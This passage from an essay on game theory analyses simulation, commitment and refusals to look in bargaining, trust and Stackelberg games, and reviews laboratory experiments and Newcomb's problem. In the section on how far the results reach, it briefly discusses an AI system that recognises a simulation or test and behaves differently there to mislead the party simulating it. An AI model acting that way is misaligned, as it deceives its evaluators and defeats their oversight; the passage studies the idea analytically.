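| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

We leave out partial trust for now. If Alice reads the program and finds that it always cooperates, she will trust the robot. But she would also trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob might as well send that one. He can lower the rate to 83.3%, where Alice's average payoff from trusting is zero. The fee for reading the program doesn't affect her decision to trust, because she has already paid it. Alice can foresee that she will never earn back the fee, so she doesn't read the program. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a robot that defects, and Alice refuses to deal with him.

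Alice can also offer partial trust, which pays her more than full trust if the robot's chance of cooperating is below about 88%. Bob earns much less from partial trust, so he sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, which makes full trust worth roughly $5,900 to Alice. If reading the program costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes reads it and sometimes offers partial trust without reading. Bob mostly sends the 88% robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

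The 2024 paper generalises both results. Reading probabilities can't produce an outcome better for both players if the weaker agent sees the stronger one's move before acting. The weaker agent can then respond harshly to every move but one, and make that move barely acceptable. The stronger agent gets only what it could have guaranteed itself anyway, so it has no reason to spend resources on reading the probabilities. But if the stronger agent can vary how much it trusts, and full trust gives the weaker agent a high enough payoff, reading them can still benefit both. It can also benefit both in some games that require coordination as well as trust.

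For a stronger agent in the commitment game, seeing only the probabilities is worse than seeing the exact move. A weaker agent that expects its probabilities to be seen can use a program that plays L just under a third of the time. U is then slightly better than D for the stronger agent, so it plays U and averages about 0.67, while the weaker agent averages about 2.33. With exact prediction, the stronger agent would get 1 and the weaker agent 2. By mixing its moves, the weaker agent has reduced the stronger agent's payoff to about what it could have guaranteed itself without simulating, by playing U two-thirds of the time.

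In other ways, unpredictable randomness makes simulation less harmful. It fixes the password problem, because a stronger agent that reads the weaker one's program learns only that the password will be random, so the partners can do business again. In the 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which reading probabilities can make both players better off but exact prediction can't. They also prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when this kind of simulation is allowed, including those in which the players randomise. In chicken, both drivers can keep choosing at random if simulating has any positive price, because it would only confirm the odds of one in ten.

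### How far the results reach

The harm in the commitment game depends on assuming that a stronger agent that simulates will always best-respond. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption in both papers, and in the first they explain that it rules out threats the stronger agent would have no reason to carry out. If the weaker agent knew that the stronger one would simulate it and play D regardless, it would get nothing from playing R, so it would play L and the stronger agent would get its payoff of 2 back.

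The models also assume that what the stronger agent reads is accurate. In practice, the other side could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it, as Kovařík and colleagues point out. A capable AI system might also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. In the commitment game, a weaker agent that showed R in the simulation and then played L would get 3 and leave the stronger agent with 0. A stronger agent that trusts a misleading simulation can therefore do even worse than one that sees the weaker agent's true commitment and yields to it.

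*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives examples in which a simulator repeatedly tests an agent that can't tell a test from real use, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. An agent that gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well still has reason to behave well most of the time, because it can't remember whether earlier tests took place. But the simulator follows a fixed rule, so these examples can't show whether the ability to simulate hurts a simulator that chooses its own strategy.

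In both of Kovařík and colleagues' models, only one player can simulate the other. If two programs simulated each other, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) avoids this by having the players watch a simulation of their own encounter together. At each level, the simulated players have a fixed chance of first watching another simulation. This is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, so any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium. In the demand game, this would include both an even split and a 9–1 split in either direction, so letting both players simulate doesn't determine who yields.

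Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, found a similarly wide range of equilibria for programs that simulate each other and have access to the same random numbers. The range is narrower without shared random numbers.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) extended the study of programs that read each other to cases where each gets only partial information about the other. Its experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation the equilibria could sustain. Cooperation also became more common in a model where successful strategies spread. This fits the finding that simulation can help in trust games.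 But the prisoner's dilemma has no counterpart to the demand for $9, because yielding to a player who defects is never a best response. The experiments therefore don't show how partial information would affect the better-informed side in a bargaining game.

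## When a refusal to look is believed, and when it pays

In the commitment game, the stronger agent would be better off if it couldn't simulate at all. Promising to write 5 without looking may not bring the same benefit, because the stronger agent still gains by looking once the weaker agent has fixed its demand, and so will be tempted to break its promise. A weaker agent that expects it to look will write 9.

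In the 1956 essay, Schelling considers two people who bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer absolutely once signed, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may therefore sign incompatible offers, and then there is no sale. Being out of reach helps here, because the other side's demand can't deter someone who never hears of it. If the other side knows that this person can't be reached, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a deadlock.

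A player who receives the letter but doesn't open it is in a much weaker position. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that leaving it unopened isn't rational, because the sender will have assumed that the player would read it and will have acted accordingly. Nor can anyone convincingly promise to forget something. A refusal to look therefore has to be in place before the weaker agent commits. The 1956 essay makes the same point about threats. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the sender is already bound to carry out the threat.

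### Taking away the chance to look

In one of Schelling's examples, a couple argue by telephone about where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. Her husband can't change her mind because she can no longer hear him, and he knows it. If she had hung up without saying where she was going, he would still know that further argument was useless, but he wouldn't know where to meet her.

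A refusal to look works only if the other side realises that its messages can't get through. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to keep moving, catch nobody's eye and ignore the jeers, so that the crowd can see they aren't taking in its threats. If the rioters thought the soldiers had understood a threat, they might commit themselves to it and then have to carry it out, which would harm both sides.

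Sometimes a person can gain just by appearing not to look. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, describe a pedestrian who stares at the ground on a busy street so that other people step aside. Schelling's version is a driver who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. If the driver plainly saw the signal and ignored it, the officer would have to write a ticket. If the driver seems not to have seen it, the officer considers the driver merely stupid and attends to more pressing business. The tactic works only if the other person is fooled or doesn't care. Anyone who suspects the pedestrian of peeking can walk straight on and expect the pedestrian to step aside.

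Even a genuine and visible refusal fails against an opponent who is already committed. In 1957, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks, relying on the train drivers to see them and stop. Schelling suggests that a driver could respond by setting the train moving slowly forward, climbing down in full view, and getting back on after walking through the station. The strikers would then have to clear the track themselves. They could defeat this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but they would have to tell the driver before the driver left the cab, or the train would run them over.

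A player can also hand the decision to someone who can't look. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer hears its debtors' pleas or threats. Schelling's essay describes a messenger who carries a final offer so far from the sender that new instructions can't arrive before time runs out. In the demand game, the stronger agent could give the number 5 to a delegate with no computer and no authority to change the number. But this fails if the agent can still reach the delegate, because the agent can look, see the 9 and send a new number.

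A program might offer its source code as evidence that it won't simulate the weaker agent. Kovařík and colleagues compare their simulation games to games between programs that read each other's code, except that only the stronger player reads the other's code. To prove that it won't look, the stronger agent has to let the weaker one read its code too, before the weaker one fixes its demand. But a weaker agent that can't predict a large, capable program may also be unable to check that the program never runs a simulation. Even without a simulation, such a program might work out the demand by ordinary reasoning.

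A one-line program that takes no input and writes 5 is much easier to check. The stronger agent could send it to play in its place, as long as the weaker agent can be sure that the program won't be swapped for another. Anyone who reads the line learns both that the program can't look and what it will demand.

### When the other side rewards not looking

All these devices remove the option to look. In a continuing relationship, a player who could look may still have good reason not to, if a partner can see them looking and leave. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate without Looking* (2015). In each round, one player can check how much they would gain by betraying the other, then decides whether to cooperate. The partner sees whether the player checked and what they decided, then chooses whether to continue.

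Suppose cooperation earns the first player $1 a round and the relationship would last ten rounds on average, so it is worth $10. Betrayal would pay $2 in nine rounds out of ten and $30 in the other, but it ends the relationship. A player who checks the payoff from betrayal every round will cooperate until it is $30 and then betray. If the partner earns $1 from each round of cooperation but loses $20 when betrayed, dealing with such a player costs the partner $1.10 a round on average, so the partner does better to leave anyone who checks.

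The first player therefore shouldn't check. Betraying the partner would earn $4.80 on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30), while cooperating without checking earns $10. The player gives up the occasional $30, but checking for it would mean losing the partner.

Such a reward is harder to arrange in the demand game. A weaker agent that has written 9 benefits only if the stronger one finds out, so it has no reason to punish looking. The model fits the password example better, because the weaker agent there would accept the partnership if it could see that the stronger one never looked.

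### What a doubtful, blurred or costly view does to a commitment

Many refusals to look are only partly believable. The weaker agent may think the stronger one will probably not look, or that it can look only imperfectly or by giving up some of its payoff. Economists have studied these cases in Stackelberg games, where the leader corresponds to the weaker agent and the follower to the stronger one.

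*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) studies a case where the leader knows only the chance that the follower will see its move. Two firms each choose an output. If the follower can't see the leader's output, both firms produce a normal amount and each earns 6. If the follower is certain to see it, the leader produces more and earns 7, while the follower cuts back and earns 2.

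Suppose the follower produces the normal amount whenever it can't see the leader's move. A large output then earns the leader 7 if the follower sees it and 4 if not, while the normal output earns 6 either way. The leader therefore chooses the large output only if the chance that the follower sees is above two-thirds. Up to two-thirds, the follower keeps its 6, even though it often sees the leader's move. Between two-thirds and three-quarters, the leader randomises. Once the chance reaches three-quarters, the only equilibrium gives the leader its full advantage.

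A refusal to look can also work in the demand game and in chicken, even if the weaker agent thinks it will probably be broken. In the demand game, if the stronger agent writes 5 whenever it doesn't look, the weaker agent gains by demanding 9 only if the chance of a look is above 5/9, the same threshold as for the accuracy of the stronger agent's predictions. In chicken, if the stronger driver goes straight whenever they don't look, the weaker driver gains by going straight only if that chance is above 9/11.

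**A blurred view.** Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small game that illustrates the argument, with payoffs in German marks and the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
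|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, it gives way to a push and otherwise holds firm, so the leader pushes and gets 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, holding back is better for the leader no matter what the follower does, so the leader holds back and gets 3.20.

Suppose instead that the follower misreads the leader's move one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will push, it will dismiss any sign of holding back as a misreading and give way. The leader would then rather hold back and collect 6.40, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader will hold back, it will dismiss any sign of a push, so the leader has no reason to push. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it is the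 same as when the follower sees nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell had no good reason to leave out randomised strategies. With the same 1% error, there is an equilibrium in which the leader pushes 99% of the time. The follower gives way when it sees a push, and gives way about 49% of the time when it sees the leader hold back. The leader then averages 4.78, almost as much as if the follower had a perfect view. Even with a 10% error, the leader averages 4.60. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that Bagwell's kind of game always has an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small, and proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it out.

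Bagwell's argument helps the stronger agent less in bargaining than it might seem to, even if one accepts the restriction to strategies without randomising. In Huck and Müller's game, pushing stops being an equilibrium as soon as the follower can't see. But in the demand game, 9 for the weaker agent and 1 for the stronger is an equilibrium even when both choose blind, so noise can't eliminate it, though it can allow other splits to be equilibria too. If the stronger agent is certain that the weaker one wrote 5, it will treat an apparent 9 as a misreading and write 5, and a weaker agent that knows this will write 5 too.

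**Costly observation.** Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied followers who can see the leader's move perfectly but have to pay to look. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, summarise the result. Even a tiny cost destroys the leader's advantage if nobody randomises, but randomising restores it if the cost is low enough. As in the simulation games, followers won't pay to see a move they are already certain of, and the leader can't influence them with a move they don't see.

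Huck and Müller's payoffs also show how the leader can keep its advantage by randomising. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.08, the leader can push 95% of the time. The follower looks half the time and otherwise gives way without looking. The leader still gets its full 4.80 on average, and it holds back just often enough to make looking worth the 0.08. As in the commitment game, the follower's looking keeps the leader from holding back more often. This kind of equilibrium exists whenever looking reduces the follower's payoff by less than 0.80, the most that seeing the leader's move could be worth to the follower. A stronger agent that wants to protect itself by lowering its own payoff from simulating may therefore have to lower it a lot.

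A leader can't always keep its advantage by randomising. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy studied, two rivals spend effort to win a prize, as when two pressure groups lobby for opposing laws. The leader always has one best level of effort, so it never randomises. The follower can work out that level and never pays to see it, so the leader loses the advantage of moving first if looking costs anything at all. In a tournament, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, which also depends on luck. A long jumper, for example, wants to know how far a rival has jumped even if the rival's training was entirely predictable. If the price is low enough, the follower looks and the leader keeps its advantage.

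The value of commitment also depends on what information the follower can buy. Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise an observation to pay for, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment (*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*).

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think that these results make commitment look more fragile than it is. A follower ignores the leader's actual move only if it is certain what the leader will do, and people are rarely that sure of each other. *The Fragility of Commitment* by Morgan and Várdy (2013) supports this. In many standard games, a small observation cost leaves everyone with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible, but commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational. A stronger agent that is unsure what kind of opponent it faces has a similar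 reason to look.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) shows that seeing less can also cause deals to fail. If a responder sees an ultimatum offer imperfectly, the responder must sometimes reject it, even when both players know each other's preferences, and rejection becomes more likely as the view gets noisier. But when the players take turns making offers, a player gains from seeing the opponent's offers less precisely.

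### How many stubborn opponents a refusal can survive

Suppose the stronger agent has made its refusal to look believable. Some opponents may be committed to demanding 9 whatever the stronger agent does or seems likely to do. Others would commit to demanding 9 only if they expected the stronger agent to see the commitment and yield, and would otherwise choose their best response. Let *p* be the share of opponents in the first group. The stronger agent can't tell which opponents these are without looking.

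An agent that always looks and yields gets $1 from everyone. If everyone knows that the agent will write 5 without looking, it gets nothing from the share *p* and $5 from the rest, who now do best by writing 5 too. It averages $5(1 − *p*), which is more than $1 if *p* is below 0.8.

In chicken, a driver who looks and yields always gets −1. A driver who goes straight without looking gets −10 against the share *p* of opponents who also go straight and 1 against the rest, who yield, for an average of 1 − 11*p*. This is better than −1 only if *p* is below 2/11, about 18%.

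| Share committed regardless | Demand game: looks and yields | Demand game: writes 5 without looking | Chicken: looks and yields | Chicken: goes straight without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.50 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 18% (2/11) | 1 | 4.09 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.50 | −1 | −4.50 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | −1 | −7.80 |

These figures are calculated from the payoff tables and don't measure how common stubborn opponents are. They apply when the players meet once and care only about the payoffs shown, *p* doesn't depend on what the stronger agent does, and all the other opponents believe the refusal. An opponent who disbelieves the refusal will demand 9 and has to be counted in *p*.

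The break-even point also depends on what the stubborn opponents demand. If they demand $6 instead of $9, an agent that looks gets $4 from them and still gets $1 from the others, so it averages 1 + 3*p*. Writing 5 without looking is then better only if *p* is below 0.5. Refusing to look is less attractive when stubborn opponents are moderate, because the agent loses more by failing to agree with them.

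Refusing to look returns the players to the game in which both choose blind, which has twelve equilibria. In one of these, the weaker agent writes 9 and the stronger agent, expecting this, writes 1. A stronger agent with a reputation for timidity can therefore refuse to look and still end up with $1. To get the $5, it also needs the weaker agent to know that it will demand 5.

In the demand game, this expectation can sustain itself. If uncommitted opponents write 5, a blind agent prefers writing 5 to writing 1 whenever *p* is below 80%, so it needs no further commitment. In Chicken, if the uncommitted drivers swerve, a blind driver averages 1 − 11*p* by going straight and −*p* by swerving, so it prefers to go straight only if *p* is below 10%. Between 10% and 18%, the driver would gain from being expected to go straight but would rather swerve when it has to choose, so it must commit to going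 straight as well as refuse to look.

The same reasoning applies to demands other than 5. If the stronger agent could make a demand of 9 equally believable, the uncommitted opponents would do best to write 1, and the stronger agent would average 9(1 − *p*). It would then be the Stackelberg leader, though the weaker agent may try to establish its own demand first.

Even an agent that benefits from its reputation for not looking would gain by looking in secret. If 20% of opponents are committed regardless and the rest write 5, the agent averages $4 without looking. A secret look would raise this to $4.20, because the agent could yield to the committed opponents and collect $1 from each. If *p* is the share of committed opponents, the secret look is worth *p* dollars. Schelling treats a commitment as a penalty that players attach to their own other options. The agent could create such a penalty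 by agreeing to forfeit more than *p* dollars if a third party catches it looking. In chicken, a secret look is worth 9*p* because it prevents crashes, so the forfeit would have to be nine times as large.

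## Experiments on chosen ignorance and on facing a fixed demand

When people can publicly refuse to look at a demand, most learn to do so after several rounds. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran the demand game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Two players divided 100 points, worth about $3.60, and the first player made a demand before the second did.

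In the main version, the second player decided at the start whether to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this decision before making the demand. The second player was therefore in the stronger agent's position, except that they could see the demand instead of having to predict it. If both players cared only about points, a second player who looked would get at most 1 point, because the first player could safely demand 99. Poulsen and Roos expected a second player who refused to look to get 50, since an even split is the obvious choice when neither player can see the other's demand.

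Players kept the same role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner each time. At first, fewer than 40% of the second players refused to look, but towards the end more than 85% did. Players who had earned more from earlier refusals were more likely to refuse again, so much of the change probably came from experience.

Other groups played a version in which the first player learned only after both demands were made whether the second had chosen to look, or one in which the second player always saw the demand. The average results, in points, were as follows:

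| | First player's demand | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second player publicly refuses to look** | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| **Second player publicly looks** | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| **Second player secretly refuses to look** | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| **Second player secretly looks** | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| **Second player always sees the demand** | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

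Second players earned 15 points more by publicly refusing than by publicly looking. Refusing in secret lowered their earnings by 12 points, because first players still asked for about 60 while the second players asked for 49. Most second players seem to have understood this, since 82% looked when their choice was secret. In a further version, the second player decided only after the first player had fixed the demand, and 89% looked. These results fit Schelling's argument that a refusal has to be visible and come first.

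When the choice was public, first players earned almost the same whether or not the second player looked. They asked for more when they knew the second player would see the demand, but they also lost more deals. Among second players who always saw the demand, about 22% asked for more than the remaining 35 points when the first player demanded 65, and 70% asked for more than the remaining 20 when the first player demanded 80. A demand of 65 therefore earned about 51 points on average, and a demand of 80 only 24. This probably explains why first players asked for about 60 instead of 99. Many second players were willing to give up points to punish a greedy demand, and this already protected them to some extent.

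People are slower to learn the same lesson in a more complicated game. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) surveys experiments on competing firms, including one by Fonseca, Müller and Normann with 70 students in London. Each student ran a firm and publicly announced whether it would set its output early or late. In theory, a firm that waits to see its rival's output earns 36, while two firms that both move early earn 64 each. But in sessions of 30 rounds with changing partners, the share of students who chose to move early never rose above 72%. Poulsen and Roos report a reviewer's suggestion that bargaining is easier to understand because players in the market game also have to learn how output affects profit.

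### Reading the responder's minimum

Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, tested a situation much like the responder's "$9 or nothing" rule. The responder set a minimum acceptable offer without knowing whether the proposer would look at it, and the proposer could see it for free before making an offer. A proposer who cared only about money would always look and offer exactly the minimum, and a responder who expected this would ask for nearly everything.

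Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look at them than when they couldn't. But most of the proposers who looked matched the minimum only if it was half or less. According to Conrads and Irlenbusch, about a third of proposers didn't look and offered an even split. The free information therefore hurt proposers only a little.

Over time, more of Poulsen and Tan's proposers looked, and more of them used what they saw to earn as much as they could. In Copenhagen, people instead learned with experience to stop looking. The difference makes sense, because a proposer whose refusal to look can't be seen gives up useful information and gains nothing.

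### Not knowing what an offer is worth to the other side

Conrads and Irlenbusch tested a different kind of ignorance with 592 people in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the offer or leave both players with nothing. The proposer's payoff depended only on the offer, but the responder's also depended on which of two equally likely states had occurred. The responder always knew the state. In this table, the proposer's payoff in euros comes first:

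| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 6, 1 | 4, 5 |
| **State 2** | 6, 5 | 4, 1 |

In state 2, offer A is better for both players, and almost every responder accepted it. The conflict arises in state 1, where the proposer's favourite offer leaves the responder with only €1. Conrads and Irlenbusch varied whether the proposer knew the state, and asked each responder which offers they would accept:

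| What the responder knew about the proposer | Would accept €1 in state 1 |
|---|---|
| Was told the state automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Had no way to learn the state | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to learn the state | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to learn the state | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to learn the state and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Didn't know the state, perhaps because an attempt to learn it had failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
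| Might or might not have chosen to learn the state | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Imposed ignorance clearly helped proposers. Those who couldn't learn the state earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who were told it. Responders apparently didn't blame a proposer for a bad offer when the proposer couldn't have known it was bad.

Chosen ignorance was less useful. In state 1, an informed proposer can switch to offer B, which every responder accepted, and be sure of €4. An ignorant proposer who makes offer A gets €6 or nothing, and so averages more than €4 only if more than two-thirds of responders accept. Offer A is worth about €5.60 on average at a 94% acceptance rate but about €3.50 at 58%, where the proposer would do better to look and make offer B. Earnings did not differ significantly between proposers who chose ignorance and those who chose to look.

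Ignorance worked better when the responder couldn't be sure it was deliberate. In one version, half of all attempts to learn the state failed, so an ignorant proposer might have tried to learn it. Acceptance rose to 68%, just above the break-even point, and ignorant proposers earned €5.20, compared with €4.83 for those who learned the state.

The groups were small, and the difference between 58% and 40% could easily be due to chance. The responders' answers to a hypothetical question give some further support. Of the 35 responders whose proposer had chosen to learn the state, 14 would accept the €1, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had stayed ignorant.

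Responders also seem to have penalized proposers for looking, since someone who chooses to learn that an offer is bad and still makes it has no excuse. They were less willing to accept €1 from a proposer who had chosen to find out the state than from one who had been told it automatically.

Of the 23 proposers who chose ignorance, 19 expected the responder to accept the €1, but only 10 thought the responder would have accepted it if the proposer had looked. Proposers who chose to look tended to believe the opposite. Proposers may also have chosen ignorance to spare their own consciences, but the share who chose it fell from 24% to 12% when responders couldn't see the choice, which suggests that some were using it to influence the responder.

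These results support Schelling's general claim that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer. They are weaker evidence about a stronger agent facing a fixed demand, because the responders hadn't committed to anything. Ignorance also helped the proposers by protecting them from blame, whereas a stronger agent needs it to keep itself from giving in.

### Not looking to avoid the urge to punish

People also avoid information for reasons unrelated to bargaining power. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* (Offer and colleagues, 2024) reports an ultimatum experiment with 1,370 people. A responder might receive an offer of 10 cents without knowing whether the proposer had started with 20 cents, which would make the offer fair, or with 100. The responder could find out for free by clicking a button.

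Of the responders who had a choice, 53% chose not to know the proposer's starting sum. They rejected 6% of unfair offers, while those who clicked the button to see the sum rejected 39%. Responders in another group, who saw the sum automatically, rejected 19%.

Responders chose whether to look, so the gap between 6% and 39% doesn't measure the effect of ignorance. Overall, responders who had the choice rejected 21% of unfair offers, about the same as the group that learned the sum automatically. Offer and colleagues had expected fewer rejections when people could avoid the information. They conclude that many of those inclined to punish looked and many of the others didn't. They suggest that people who stayed ignorant wanted to keep the money without feeling angry or losing self-esteem.

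The responder avoids information that would make them refuse a deal, whereas the stronger agent avoids information that would make it give in. The responder's ignorance also can't improve the offer, because the proposer has already made it.

### Do people yield to a leader's fixed choice?

Foreseeing a commitment hurts the stronger agent only if it gives in. Huck and Müller tested whether people give in, using the small game where the leader can push or hold back and the follower can give way or hold firm. In their first three sessions, 120 students in Berlin played five rounds each, with a new partner every time. Followers saw the leader's choice either perfectly or with a 1% or 10% chance of error.

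Bagwell's argument implies that with any chance of error, followers should ignore what they see and leaders should hold back. After some practice, people did neither. With a 1% chance of error, the number of leaders who pushed rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% chance, it rose from 7 to 14. Among another 22 students who played ten rounds with a 10% chance of error, it rose from 3 out of 11 to 9.

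Leaders learned to push because followers nearly always gave way. When the error-prone signal indicated a push, followers held firm in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller compared four levels of signal quality in the published version of the study and also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Oddly, leaders pushed less reliably when followers could see the leaders' choices perfectly. Only 14 of these 20 leaders pushed in the last round. Huck and Müller suspected boredom, because the game was very simple and many of the leaders had switched for no obvious reason after two or three rounds.

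Followers resist more in games with more options. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Huck and colleagues in which 134 students ran firms that chose how much to produce. In theory, the leader makes 12 units and earns 72, while the follower makes 6 and earns 36. When partners changed, leaders usually made fewer than 12 units and followers made more than their best response.

The payoffs may explain the difference. A follower who answers 12 units with 8 instead of 6 cuts their own profit by a ninth, from 36 to 32, and the leader's by a third, from 72 to 48. In Huck and Müller's small game, a follower who resists the leader loses two-thirds of their payoff, which falls from 2.40 marks to 0.80. Followers therefore lose a much smaller share of their payoff by resisting in the larger game, and a leader who expects resistance has good reason to choose a smaller quantity.

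Followers also have less reason to resist when following pays better than leading. In another experiment in Hildenbrand's survey, Kübler and Müller had 120 students run firms that competed on price. In theory, the leader earns 58 and the follower 68, while firms that choose at the same time earn 53 each. With changing partners, median prices in the last five rounds matched the theory. This game resembles Leader more than chicken, because a player who gives way still earns more than when both choose at the same time.

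In the experiments above, followers saw the leader's choice, or a signal of it, automatically. In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) let followers decide whether to pay to see the leader's choice. Leaders kept most of their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose, which does not happen in the equilibrium where leaders keep their full advantage by randomising.

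### Learning programs and language models

Programs can fall into the same trap without simulating their opponents. In 2001, the computer scientists Michael Littman and Peter Stone described a strategy called Bully for repeated games. Bully finds the action that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent best-responded, and plays that action in every round. In chicken, this means always going straight. An opponent that learns only from its own payoffs will crash a few times and then start to swerve.

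Such a learner ends up with the same payoff as a known predictor would, −1 a round to Bully's +1. Refusing to simulate wouldn't protect it, because it discovers the commitment by trial and error. To protect itself, it would have to stop adapting to what it learned, and its opponent would have to notice and respond. Bully never changes its action, so refusing to adapt would only cause more crashes against it.

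More recent experiments have let programs learn from each other or read parts of each other's code, but they haven't tested the decision not to predict an opponent. No published experiment with language-model agents seems to isolate that decision either. A proper test would let the same model either predict its opponent or publicly give up the ability to do so, and would measure how the opponent's demand changed.

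Results from people may not carry over to such a model. The second players in Copenhagen earned 31 points when they looked, instead of the 1 point that theory predicts, because many would rather have nothing than accept a greedy demand. A program that maximizes only its own payoff would accept 1 point, so it would gain much more from a believable refusal to look. The Copenhagen software also enforced every refusal and reported it truthfully to the other player. Outside a laboratory, an agent would need another way to prove that it hadn't looked.

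### Opponents who would not have adjusted

In the main Copenhagen version, every first player learned whether the second player would look at the demand before having to choose one, so a refusal to look could influence all of them. A stronger agent may also meet opponents whose commitments are fixed regardless of what it does. The experiment included no such opponents, though Poulsen and Roos could have added them by replacing some first players with a computer that always made the same demand.

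Their averages still allow a rough estimate. Suppose some first players demand 63 whatever the second player does. A second player who publicly refuses to look and asks for 50 gets nothing from them and about 46 points from everyone else. A second player who looks gets about 31 points from both groups. Refusing to look therefore gives the second player more points on average only if fewer than a third of first players are committed to demanding 63. This limit is lower than the 80% in the $10 game because the demands here are more moderate than the $9 demands in that game.

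## The agent-simulates-predictor puzzle

The agent-simulates-predictor puzzle is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which someone has to make a choice that has already been predicted. Unlike in the bargaining games, where the weaker player profits from what the stronger one gives up, the weaker player here has no stake in the outcome. The stronger player still loses almost a million dollars by simulating the weaker one.

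### Newcomb's problem

A person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the person and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected them to take that box alone.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
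| **Takes the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, and the choice can't change what it holds. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, therefore recommends taking both. But if the predictor is good, most people who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability *R* about both kinds of people, those who take one box get $1,000,000*R* on average, and those who take both get $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *R*). Taking one box has the higher average when *R* is above 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better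 than chance.

The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus. Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. If the predictor accurately simulates the person's thoughts, Neal recommends taking one box, because the person can't tell whether they are the simulation, and the simulation's choice decides what goes in the box.

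In Neal's statement of the standard problem, people may know everything about the set-up except the prediction itself. The variant removes that exception.

### A predictor that the agent can run

Gary Drescher proposed the variant in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already found similar problems in versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

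The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program to the end and see the prediction before choosing. The predictor can't run the agent, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons correctly from those facts. The agent is the stronger player, and the predictor is in the same position as the human who writes 9 in the demand game.

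Suppose the agent runs the predictor and finds that the opaque box is full. It can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one, so it takes both. If it finds that the opaque box is empty, it again takes both, because that gets it $1,000 rather than nothing.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, because the reasoning is short and reaches the same conclusion in both cases. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent runs the predictor, sees that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

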